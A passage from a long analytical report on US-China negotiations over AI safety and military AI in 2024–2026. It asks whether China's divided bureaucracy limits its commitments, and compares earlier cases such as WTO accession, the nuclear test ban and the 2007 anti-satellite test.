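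The AI talks have not moved noticeably slower than the trade talks, even though China was much keener on trade and its trade officials had far more practice dealing with Americans. Trump and Xi also agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which started work in late September. Its farm group first met on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI dialogue also had its first session in September, with the next due in November. Much of the delay on AI may therefore just be the normal pace of talks between the two governments.

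Trade has produced more concrete results. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended a pause on its restrictions on exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped to fulfil a pledge from the May summit. One ministry could extend the pause and one company could sign the order, whereas a promise on frontier models would involve several bodies. This fits the view that China's divided bureaucracy is a real limit, but China also badly wants to keep the trade truce, which could explain the difference just as well.

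### The unanswered proposal on testing

China has come closest to a refusal on the subject of testing. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for evaluating advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. The Chinese summary of the planned dialogue had mentioned only AI's risks and benefits. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and neither government announced an exchange on testing.

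Exchanging methods requires fewer agencies than exchanging results, and the CAC's own bodies could do much of the work. So if He Lifeng's team had rejected an exchange of methods or kept changing the subject, it would be considerably more likely that China was using its divided bureaucracy as a bargaining tactic.

But we don't know that they did. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced after returning home that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, so the guardrails may or may not include testing. The two sides may also have left the subject for the session that UDN expected on 27 November, but there is no public account of that session.

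The two countries may also mean different things by an exchange on testing. Asia Society describes Chinese researchers who argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model. People in Washington can easily see this argument as an attempt to obtain American technology. The US government had already used its export rules to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5. Talks on testing could therefore stall even if the CAC had full authority and Xi wanted a deal.

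For now, China's silence on testing slightly favours the view that its divided bureaucracy is a bargaining tactic. The evidence would be much stronger if an American account described a clear proposal and a clear Chinese refusal.

### How much is Washington's doing?

Thirty months passed between the Geneva meeting and the Shenzhen summit, and only the last six came after the Beijing summit of 2026. Joe Biden was in office for the first eight months. He and Xi agreed on the Lima statement in that time, but the two governments held no second round of talks. It is unclear which side was responsible for the lack of a second round.

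Almost 16 of the 30 months fell between Trump's return to office and the Beijing summit. Asia Society notes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind the American delegation survived the change of president. Since Washington showed little interest in reviving the talks, we can explain why they produced nothing in this period without pointing to Chinese ministries or tactics.

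Beijing could still have made promises on its own or a public offer to bring Washington back to talks. Instead, it put its effort into the United Nations and a proposed international AI organisation. That choice is poor evidence that Beijing was unwilling to make concessions, because governments rarely make them when the other side isn't bargaining.

American agencies are divided in much the same way as Chinese ones. If Beijing asked to see safety tests on a new American model, Bessent could not simply order them. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the benchmark for deciding which models it covers is classified. The National Security Agency, the White House's cyber office and the Energy Department all have some claim to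 a role.

Bessent's department has little experience with AI policy, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate other departments. The White House cyber office had been trying to take the lead on frontier models, and KJZZ reports that Trump replaced its director after a series of technology outages.

The divisions extend to chips, which matter a lot to Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent played down the differences after Shenzhen, saying that everyone was following Trump's instructions. But on 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies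 rent in overseas data centres. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably have wondered whether his American counterparts could deliver any concession on chips.

MOFCOM said that the new rules violated understandings between the two presidents. Yet Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognised that different American agencies had "different practices", and that it was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. He was attributing an unwelcome American decision to divisions in the American bureaucracy, much as some Americans explain Chinese behaviour. He may have believed this, but it was also a convenient explanation for a government that wanted to put off retaliating.

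American divisions have reportedly slowed an agreement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a planned memorandum on preventing military accidents has made slow progress amid differing views within the US administration. No comparable report attributes a particular delay in the AI talks to a Chinese ministry.

Trump's position has also been hard to follow. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, and within days he was promising joint guardrails with Xi. Even Chinese officials willing to make a specific promise might have waited to learn what the Americans would promise in return.

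Washington's conduct explains most of the long silence after 2024 and probably a good part of the vagueness since. It does not explain why China promised Britain nothing specific or why CnAISDA turned out so weak. Only one specific American proposal on frontier models, the notification mechanism, is known to have reached the Chinese side, and China agreed to it in outline within a week. Evidence that Beijing has been dodging commitments in this field would have to include a request that it dodged, and the exchange on testing is so far the only candidate.

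## The record on military uses

If divided authority ever stops Chinese negotiators from making promises, it is most likely to do so on military AI. A Foreign Ministry official who needs the CAC's help with a promise on civilian AI can ask a senior leader to arrange it, but cannot get help this way from the armed forces, which are not part of the government.

### Who can commit the PLA

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), so neither the premier nor the foreign minister has any authority over it. China's defence ministry mainly manages the PLA's dealings with foreign armed forces and commands no troops. Dong Jun became defence minister in December 2023 without the CMC seat that earlier ministers usually had. An American defence secretary who negotiates with him is therefore talking to someone with much less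 power than the title suggests.

If the Americans proposed that neither side let AI choose targets without a person's approval, the MFA could not accept the proposal or make the CMC study it. Someone would have to take it to Xi, the only person who commands both the diplomats and the armed forces, or to an officer close to him willing to raise it.

The same arrangement makes a military promise simpler in one respect, because a promise about nuclear weapons might need only an order from Xi, whereas sharing the results of safety tests would involve the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC and private companies. The studies that Lieberthal and Lampton collected in 1992 also found much less bargaining in the armed forces than in the economic agencies. Lack of authority is therefore a severe limit on a diplomat but a much weaker one on Xi, so it explains why a diplomat did not offer a narrow military promise but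 not why Xi didn't.

Xi may have few people left to advise him on such a promise. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chair of the CMC, and Miao Hua, who had run its political work. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chair, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Of the seven men who formed the CMC in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, its head of discipline, remained.

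Liu's fall matters for talks with Washington because he was the counterpart of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officer. The holders of the two posts spoke by video in December 2023, after more than a year without contact at that level. The fear among generals that Foreign Affairs described gives anyone who takes over such a role an obvious reason to say nothing new to Americans. The purges probably made it harder for anyone below Xi to speak for the PLA. They may also have made it easier for Xi to impose a decision, because fewer generals have the standing to object. Since Xi ordered the purges, any shortage of military negotiators is partly his own doing, which fits the by-design reading.

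### The arms control talks of 2023

On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese diplomats met in Washington for their first arms control consultation in years. Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the MFA's arms control department, led the Chinese side, as he later did in the AI dialogue with Britain. According to the State Department's summary, Stewart asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical ways of reducing risks, including in outer space. The summary does not mention AI, but the meeting is useful evidence because diplomats led talks on a subject that belongs to the PLA.

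In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that China had declined a follow-up meeting and had not replied in substance to the options the United States had suggested.

This is what we would expect if Sun lacked authority. He could listen to a proposal about missile launches or satellites, but only the PLA could say whether it was acceptable, and the PLA had little reason to answer a question from the MFA. However, Beijing would have behaved the same way if its leaders had already decided to keep their growing nuclear arsenal secret. China has argued for decades that secrecy protects a smaller nuclear force, so it could have turned the Americans down without any quarrel between the MFA and the PLA.

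On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China was suspending discussion of another round of arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. He said the sales had damaged the political atmosphere and that Washington would have to respect China's core interests before talks could continue. The State Department accused China of following Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while it was at odds with Washington over other issues.

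Lin's explanation fits neither reading very well. If divided authority was the obstacle, China did not need to suspend the talks, since they could have continued without producing anything. On the tactical reading, Beijing uses its divisions to avoid saying no, but here it refused publicly and gave a political reason. The suspension is good evidence that China was unwilling to continue then. It is also evidence that Beijing does not need a bureaucratic excuse, at least when it can blame Washington for something the Chinese public cares about.

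Taiwan may not have been the real reason. By July, the MFA had gone eight months without answering the American suggestions, and blaming Taiwan was less embarrassing than admitting that the PLA would not cooperate. Or the PLA may have wanted to end the talks, and the MFA supplied the explanation. Still, Beijing has often cut military contacts over Taiwan. In August 2022, it cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island. The PLA had taken part in some of these, so a lack of the right officials cannot explain why China cancelled them.

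China applied Lin's condition flexibly. In October 2024 the US government approved another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $2 billion. Three weeks later, Xi made a joint statement with Biden about AI and nuclear weapons.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout contained both points in almost the same words, which makes Lima much better evidence of what China accepted than a claim that only one government reported.

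Geopolitechs considers it the first time the two countries' leaders formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between them.

Washington had long wanted something like it. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their own nuclear weapons. Shortly before Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but no such pledge followed. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise as the three allies. Beijing therefore took at least a year to agree to one sentence, or two and a half years counting from the allies' statement.

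Neither readout identifies who in Beijing had hesitated, or why Xi accepted the sentence when he did. The PLA is the obvious candidate because the sentence concerns the military, but its power to object doesn't show that it did. Assuming so would take for granted that the bureaucracy is a real limit, which is the claim being tested. Xi himself might have hesitated. He could reasonably have wondered why he should give a departing American president a success, or whether the sentence would lead to demands for inspections.

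Whatever caused the delay, it ended when Xi agreed, without any public change in how China divides authority. The PLA still answered to the CMC, the MFA still had no power over the PLA, and the arms control talks remained suspended. This is close to the strong test described earlier, in which a leader changes his mind while the bureaucracy stays the same. It counts against the claim that divided authority makes military promises impossible, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that, below Xi, divided authority makes them very slow.

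China also gave up very little. It already had a long-standing policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and Xi probably would not want a machine to make the decision for him. The Lima sentence was also narrower than American policy. It covers only the decision itself, while the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. China could therefore let AI detect incoming missiles, judge whether the warning was real, and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the final order. If that person had five minutes to decide and only the machine's assessment to rely on, they might have very little control in practice.

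The two governments have not publicly expanded on the sentence. Biden left office two months later, and Washington then lost interest in AI talks for more than a year, so the lack of public follow-up is poor evidence that the PLA was obstructing Xi's decision. Neither president is known to have asked for a next step that the PLA could have blocked.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Two years later, Bessent claimed that Xi had gone much further. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to Reuters, he said later in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

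These versions would have different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack on an airfield and sends a swarm of drones that find and strike their own targets. The operation would satisfy the last version because a human launched it. It would probably violate the first, which would require a person to take part in each decision the drones made. None of the versions defines "major action" or specifies what a human has to do to be involved.

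The Chinese account doesn't mention armed forces. In Xinhua's readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout does not present this as an agreement. In the same account, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only joint result it lists is a decision to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The Chinese government gave no details or timetable for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

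This omission is not necessarily a denial, since the Chinese readout, according to the same article, also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, which matter enormously to both governments. But China published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima, so it has been willing to publicly endorse a specific statement on military AI when it had agreed to one. That makes its silence after Shenzhen a little more significant.

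No Chinese confirmation of Bessent's account has surfaced, nor has any comment from China's defence ministry. The nearest thing is a statement from the Chinese embassy in Washington, reported in ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* ("Trump says he and Xi seek moderate AI rules"). The embassy repeated Xi's general sentence about human control but did not mention military decisions.

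The American record is almost as thin. The White House published a fact sheet after the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from Shenzhen. Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that The Epoch Times asked the White House for comment and received no answer before publishing its story.

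Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI in general, but when the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ["APEC: Trump says he discussed AI with Xi and both think some limits are good"]). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

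There is also little sign that anyone had prepared it. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China during APEC in Shenzhen") mentions no military item among the plans Bessent described about a week before the summit. The AI dialogue grew out of meetings between two economic officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

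Defence officials and military officers were also missing from UDN's lists of the officials who accompanied each president in Shenzhen. Trump brought the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, his trade representative and White House aides. Xi brought Cai Qi, He Lifeng, the foreign and finance ministers and the head of the NDRC, among others.

Xi was present and chairs the Central Military Commission, so the Chinese side had all the authority it needed. The PLA's absence is therefore not the evidence of a real bureaucratic limit that it would normally be. If Xi agreed to what Bessent described, divided authority did not stop him. If he agreed only that AI should stay under human control, then Bessent stretched a general remark, and we can't learn anything from the episode about a Chinese refusal.

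A third possibility is that Xi agreed in conversation and then kept the point out of the readout. He might have wanted to consult the PLA first, which would fit the constraint reading, or to please Trump without being held to anything, which would fit the tactical one. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it's safest to treat Bessent's account as one participant's description of a conversation, and it should hardly change how likely each reading is.

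Xi took a clearer position on nuclear weapons during the same visit. He met Trump and Vladimir Putin for more than an hour, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports their declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The same article argues that three-way nuclear arms negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. This openly stated strategic reason not to accept limits would apply however well the MFA and the PLA worked together.

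Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, said of the year's three Trump–Xi summits that Xi's goal had been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The three-way declaration fits Kuo's view, since it promises another dialogue but no limits. Kuo was talking about the whole relationship, though, including trade, and Trump was equally happy to leave the details for later. Trump told a reporter on his way home that Xi agreed with him about limiting nuclear weapons, but that it was very hard for any country to say it would give up half of them.

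### What China accepts in larger groups

China has stated positions on military AI outside its talks with Washington, so we can check whether it offers other countries more than it offers Washington. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper to a conference on the UN convention that restricts inhumane weapons. The paper called on countries, especially major powers, to be cautious about military AI, to keep weapons under human control, and not to seek absolute military superiority through AI.

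China's diplomats presented the paper, though its subject was the PLA's responsibility. They presumably had the military's consent, since publishing it without that consent would have been very risky. This suggests that diplomats and the military can agree on a common position. But the paper contained only principles and didn't require the PLA to give up any weapon.

A Chinese working paper from 2022 was more precise, but its proposal would not restrict the PLA much. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that are lethal, operate with no human involvement throughout their task, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five of these features. China could support the ban and still develop drones that select their own targets, provided an operator could call them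 back.

The table compares China's choices with those of the United States. The Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Occasion | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| UN weapons convention, December 2021 | Called for human control and restraint by major powers | Opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and proposed a voluntary code |
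| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed a short call to action | Endorsed it, and launched its own declaration |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Voted in favour |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Attended but did not endorse the "blueprint for action" | Endorsed it |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Voted in favour | Voted in favour |
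| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse the declaration | Did not endorse it |

China supported the least demanding documents. The call to action in The Hague asked countries to use military AI responsibly and to keep discussing it, and the UN resolution of December 2024 mainly asked governments for their views. China did not endorse the more detailed Seoul blueprint, and it declined to sign the American declaration on military AI.

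China's pattern of signing vague texts and avoiding detailed ones doesn't clearly show whether its divided bureaucracy is a real limit or a bargaining tactic. A detailed text would need more consent from the military, so the foreign ministry might have been unable to endorse it. But a government that wanted to keep its options open would do the same. The record is also not obviously a response to Washington, since China has not publicly made a specific promise on military AI to any other country.

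In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which included a passage on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence on the same subject. The foreign ministry and the military could not have become much better coordinated in that time. The outcomes probably differed because Xi considered the Lima sentence himself, whereas the decision on Seoul may never have reached him.

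If so, the case supports a modest version of the constraint reading, in which officials without instructions refuse by default, even when their leader would accept at least part of the proposal. But the blueprint covered many other subjects, and China may have objected to one of those. Beijing may also have preferred to make the concession to Biden directly, in return for something, rather than give it away at a summit organised by American allies.

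American policy has moved away from what Washington asked of China. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI and voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it voted against a later resolution on the same subject in a UN committee, and three months later neither it nor China endorsed the A Coruña declaration. A Chinese official could fairly object to the PLA accepting rules that the Pentagon would not.

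The Pentagon has a public directive, updated in 2023, that requires its weapons to allow people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, because what is appropriate depends on the circumstances. The PLA has published nothing comparable. Publishing such a rule would be a fairly easy way for Beijing to show that it was serious, since Xi could order it without consulting any civilian ministry. But the PLA publishes very little of its doctrine on any subject.

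### From Xi's order to military practice

Lima showed that Xi can override any divisions between his diplomats and his armed forces. It is much harder to tell whether the PLA would then do what he had promised, because neither the Lima sentence nor Bessent's account includes anything that the PLA would have to change.

The PLA would have a reason to interpret a broad promise loosely. Kitsch Liao, an associate director at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. Requiring a person to approve each decision would lose some of that speed. Liao also warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who did so might sincerely believe he was obeying Xi's order.

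A promise about nuclear weapons would be the easiest to carry out. Relatively few units handle these weapons, and the CMC controls them closely. Xi could order that only he and a few named people may authorise their use, and he has every reason to enforce that order. A promise about "any military decisions" would cover drones, ships, air defences and planning software across the whole PLA. It would also involve the civilian agencies again, because state companies build most of these weapons under a defence industry regulator attached to MIIT. Divided authority would therefore matter more for a broader promise, even after Xi had made up his mind.

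Foreigners would struggle to check compliance in either case. They can count missile silos by satellite but can't see whether a person or a program chose a target. Chinese diplomats might not know either. They seemed unprepared for questions after the PLA's 2007 anti-satellite test, and a weapon's software is much easier to hide than a destroyed satellite.

The same doubts apply to the United States. Bessent has no authority over the Pentagon. Seven weeks before he described the Shenzhen understanding, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd also describes two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in war, neither of which had passed. Trump could order Hegseth to follow whatever he and Xi agreed, but he has published no such order.

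The first practical test may come from outside the AI dialogue. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. This requires the PLA to name officers, authorize them to speak, and have them answer when Americans call. A 2024 China-US Focus article expressed doubt that a hotline for AI incidents would help much, because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked badly.

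The best-known failure came in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon and China refused the US defence secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere, and the MFA gave much the same reason for suspending arms control talks the following year. Both institutions gave political reasons and neither claimed to lack authority, so the refusals look more like a shared policy than a failure to coordinate. If Xi approved a new line, the PLA stayed silent again, and he then punished the officers responsible, that would be the first good public evidence that his armed forces had failed to carry out a promise he wanted to keep.

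## Earlier Chinese negotiations whose inside story is partly known

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what the CAC or the PLA has told Xi about the AI talks. Older cases can help, because participants and scholars have described part of what happened inside the government. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) over the objections of its telecommunications ministry, and it signed a nuclear test ban that its weapons scientists wanted to delay. The third case began with a weapons test rather than a negotiation. The PLA destroyed a satellite in 2007, and the foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm it, so foreigners argued over whether the PLA had failed to inform China's own diplomats.

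### The World Trade Organization

China had been trying to join the world trade system since 1986. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington with an offer that Fewsmith (1999), in *China and the WTO*, called "unprecedentedly forthcoming". It included letting foreigners own up to 51% of some telecoms businesses. President Bill Clinton turned it down, partly because he feared that Congress would reject it. American officials also released a list of the Chinese commitments, which The China Business Review (1999) described as a giant leap, "maybe". The list showed Zhu's opponents at home what he had been willing to give up.

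On 13 April Clinton and Zhu agreed by telephone that talks would continue in Beijing by the end of the month, according to the White House's *Joint U.S.-China Statement* (1999). The American team ran into new obstacles there and left, and a European team made no new progress in ten days. On 7 May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended the talks until September.

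Outsiders suspected that the Ministry of Information Industry, which ran telecoms policy under Wu Jichuan, was causing the trouble. Wu was reputed to be more conservative than Zhu, RCR Wireless' *U.S. Cautious About China Telecom Offer* reported in April. The Heritage Foundation's *Information Ministry Chief's Resignation is a Letter to Bill Clinton* (1999) says unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal in early May that Wu had asked for a transfer to a provincial post after learning about the telecoms concessions. The South China Morning Post's *Foreign web investment hangs WTO talks* noted that foreign journalists came to treat him as the face of opposition within the government. China then backed away from the 51% figure and gradually tightened its restrictions on imported mobile phones, RCR Wireless reported.

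Washington's refusal had also changed the bargain, so a ministry's victory over the premier may not fully explain what happened. China Economic Review's *Reforms on hold* described Beijing reassessing Zhu's offer, particularly on telecoms, after it failed to win Washington over. Any government might withdraw concessions in that position, even if no minister opposed them.

Fewsmith's account appeared in November 1999, the month of the final deal. He concluded that the events of April and May had moved the issue from "bureaucratic politics" to a much harsher struggle among leaders. Zhu took most of the public criticism, and nationalist opponents accused President Jiang Zemin of "selling out the country". Wu's resistance was probably real, but it mattered more because his superiors were under attack.

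Long Yongtu, China's chief WTO negotiator, described the last day of the Beijing talks, 15 November 1999, in interviews years later. Premier Zhu Rongji joined the session and began accepting American demands. Long passed him notes warning that the State Council had not authorised the concessions, until Zhu told him to stop. If the story is accurate, Long really did lack the authority to accept those demands, but only until Zhu joined the talks. Long had years to polish the story, and it flatters Zhu, but he had little reason to invent a scene in which his boss rebuked him.

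The two governments signed their agreement that day. It capped foreign ownership at 50% in some telecoms businesses and 49% in others, so foreigners could not hold a majority in any of them. This fits Putnam's theory that real opposition at home can win a negotiator better terms. It also shows that the ministry could improve China's terms without preventing a deal.

China joined the WTO in December 2001. It cut tariffs largely as promised and revised many laws and regulations, but it opened telecoms much more slowly. Wu remained minister until 2003, and the licensing rules required companies to have very large amounts of capital to offer basic services such as fixed-line and mobile calls. Almost two decades later, American trade officials complained that no foreign firm had set up a new joint venture in basic services.

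Zhu could make a promise over the ministry's objections, but foreign companies still needed licences from the ministry. The ministry's resistance may not fully explain the outcome, because later leaders wanted strong state-owned telecoms companies and could have ordered it to grant licences if they had cared enough.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. In October 1993 China had promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which summarizes a report by Zou Yunhua, a PLA senior colonel on the Chinese delegation.

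China then tested nuclear weapons at about twice its average rate since 1964. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, counted six tests in the 25 months to July 1996. The Acronym Institute noted that one test came less than three days after other governments had agreed to extend the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. After France stopped in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

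Chinese diplomats also made demands in Geneva that few others would accept. They wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and they objected to the proposed rules on inspection. According to Medeiros (2001), the Chinese and American positions looked impossible to reconcile when the talks began.

Gill and Medeiros found that the most likely opponents of a treaty, the PLA and the laboratories that designed China's warheads, argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign rather than opposing it outright. The United States had carried out far more tests and could spend heavily on keeping its weapons reliable without them. Chinese scientists feared that if it also built effective missile defences, their smaller arsenal might no longer deter an attack. In 1996, while the foreign ministry was moving towards the treaty, the PLA supplied technical evidence against it, according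 to the Carnegie Endowment's *Chinese Reactions to the Tests*.

The two camps were not quite as neatly divided as this suggests. In early 1996, Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a ban on all explosions "unreasonable". Zou, though a military officer, had written two years earlier that a test ban was inevitable.

Later interviews in Beijing confirmed that there had been a real argument. The foreign ministry said that China's image as a responsible power was at stake, and that a treaty would create better conditions for economic growth. Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador at the talks, was especially active in making this case to military leaders. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, found that the decision took more than two years of coordination among the ministry, the defence industry and the PLA. The secretive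 force that operated China's nuclear missiles also joined the discussions, for the first time.

The leadership sided with the foreign ministry and rejected the military's advice to keep testing. But Gill and Medeiros think it had probably decided in principle to sign by 1993, before the talks began. They suggest that China's early demands in Geneva kept open the possibility of more tests and slowed the negotiations, which gave the weapons scientists time to finish their work. In early June 1996, China announced that it would test only once more, and shortly afterwards it dropped its main objections to the treaty. It carried out the last test in July and signed on 24 September, the first day it could.

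There is no simple answer to whether the Chinese were unable or unwilling to agree in 1995. The weapons scientists had real objections, and the diplomats' demands were probably partly a tactic to buy the scientists time. The leaders could have ended the delay sooner but apparently preferred to let the scientists finish. This is closest to the by-design reading, in which leaders tolerate an obstacle they could remove.

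China may also have given up less by signing than foreigners thought. In 1999 the Chinese government claimed that it had mastered the design of smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, Jiang was overruling scientists who already had much of what they needed. Foreign pressure probably helped as well. Japan had frozen part of its aid in protest at the tests. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros argues in his later book that American diplomacy played a significant part in changing China's wider policy on the spread of weapons.

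China has not acknowledged a nuclear test since July 1996, so the laboratories appear to have obeyed, but the evidence is not conclusive. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) cites several State Department reports that China has tested covertly. A global network of sensors can detect many explosions, but inspectors cannot visit the sites because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force (CAPSS, 2026). China had still not ratified the treaty in October 2025 (RNA Media, *1996 Moratorium*, 2025), but neither had the United States, so it would be unfair to count this as a sign that Chinese agencies had defied their leaders.

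### The anti-satellite test

On 11 January 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its old weather satellites more than 530 miles above the Earth. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test* (2007) explained that the test raised fears about debris and about China's ability to attack American satellites. The Bush administration asked Beijing for an explanation soon afterwards, received no substantive reply, and made the test public on 18 January.

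Mulvenon's *Rogue Warriors?* collects the Chinese responses. A foreign ministry spokesman said he had seen only the foreign reports. A defence ministry official said the ministry was "not aware of that test". Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, said Chinese diplomats, including the ambassador in Canberra, had told his government much the same. Chinese officials confirmed the test to an American diplomat in meetings on 20 and 21 January, and publicly on 23 January.

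Many foreigners suspected that the PLA had told nobody else about the anti-satellite test. The programme may have been too secret for the foreign ministry to know about it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test*. There was some precedent, as interviews in Beijing strongly suggested that the navy had not warned the ministry before a Chinese submarine passed through Japanese waters in November 2004. Some American officials even wondered whether Hu Jintao, the president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, had known the details.

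Others found this hard to believe. The Space Review reported that Dean Cheng, an analyst at the CNA Corporation, said the Chinese system worked by consensus, so the PLA had probably secured agreement to the test early on. The United States had also detected tests of the missile in 2005 and 2006 and said nothing in public, so Chinese leaders might have expected it to stay silent again.

Mulvenon considered whether Hu knew nothing, knew about the programme but not the date, or knew everything and misjudged how foreigners would react. He thought the second most plausible, but warned that "we may never know for sure". The more Hu knew in advance, the harder it is to explain why his government had no statement ready. When China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, it published a long disarmament proposal the same day.

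No document or memoir from the leadership appears to have settled the question since. But Mulvenon suggested that a useful clue would be whether Hu punished anyone. He named Chen Bingde, who ran the PLA department that had almost certainly conducted the test, as a possible target. In September 2007 Chen instead became chief of the General Staff, one of the most senior posts in the PLA. Hu therefore probably didn't think Chen had deceived him, though he might have excused a failure to mention the date.

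The foreign ministry probably did not know about the test at first. That explains its early silence better than its silence after 18 January, when the news was widely reported and the ministry could have asked the PLA. By then the diplomats may have been waiting for someone to approve a statement. Only Hu had formal authority over both the ministry and the PLA. Once the government had settled on an answer, its diplomats repeated it consistently.

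China had made no promise about anti-satellite weapons, so the PLA had no specific commitment to comply with afterwards. But the government handled a similar event much better three years later, when state media announced a January 2010 missile interceptor test the same day. The PLA and the civilian authorities could evidently coordinate an announcement when required to.

### When leaders overruled their agencies

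In both negotiations, the agencies that outsiders suspected of resisting were resisting, but neither Wu's ministry nor the weapons laboratories could prevent an agreement once the leaders had decided. Zhu settled the last WTO questions in a day, and China resolved its main objections to the test ban within weeks of announcing its final test. Xi similarly accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons quickly after a long delay.

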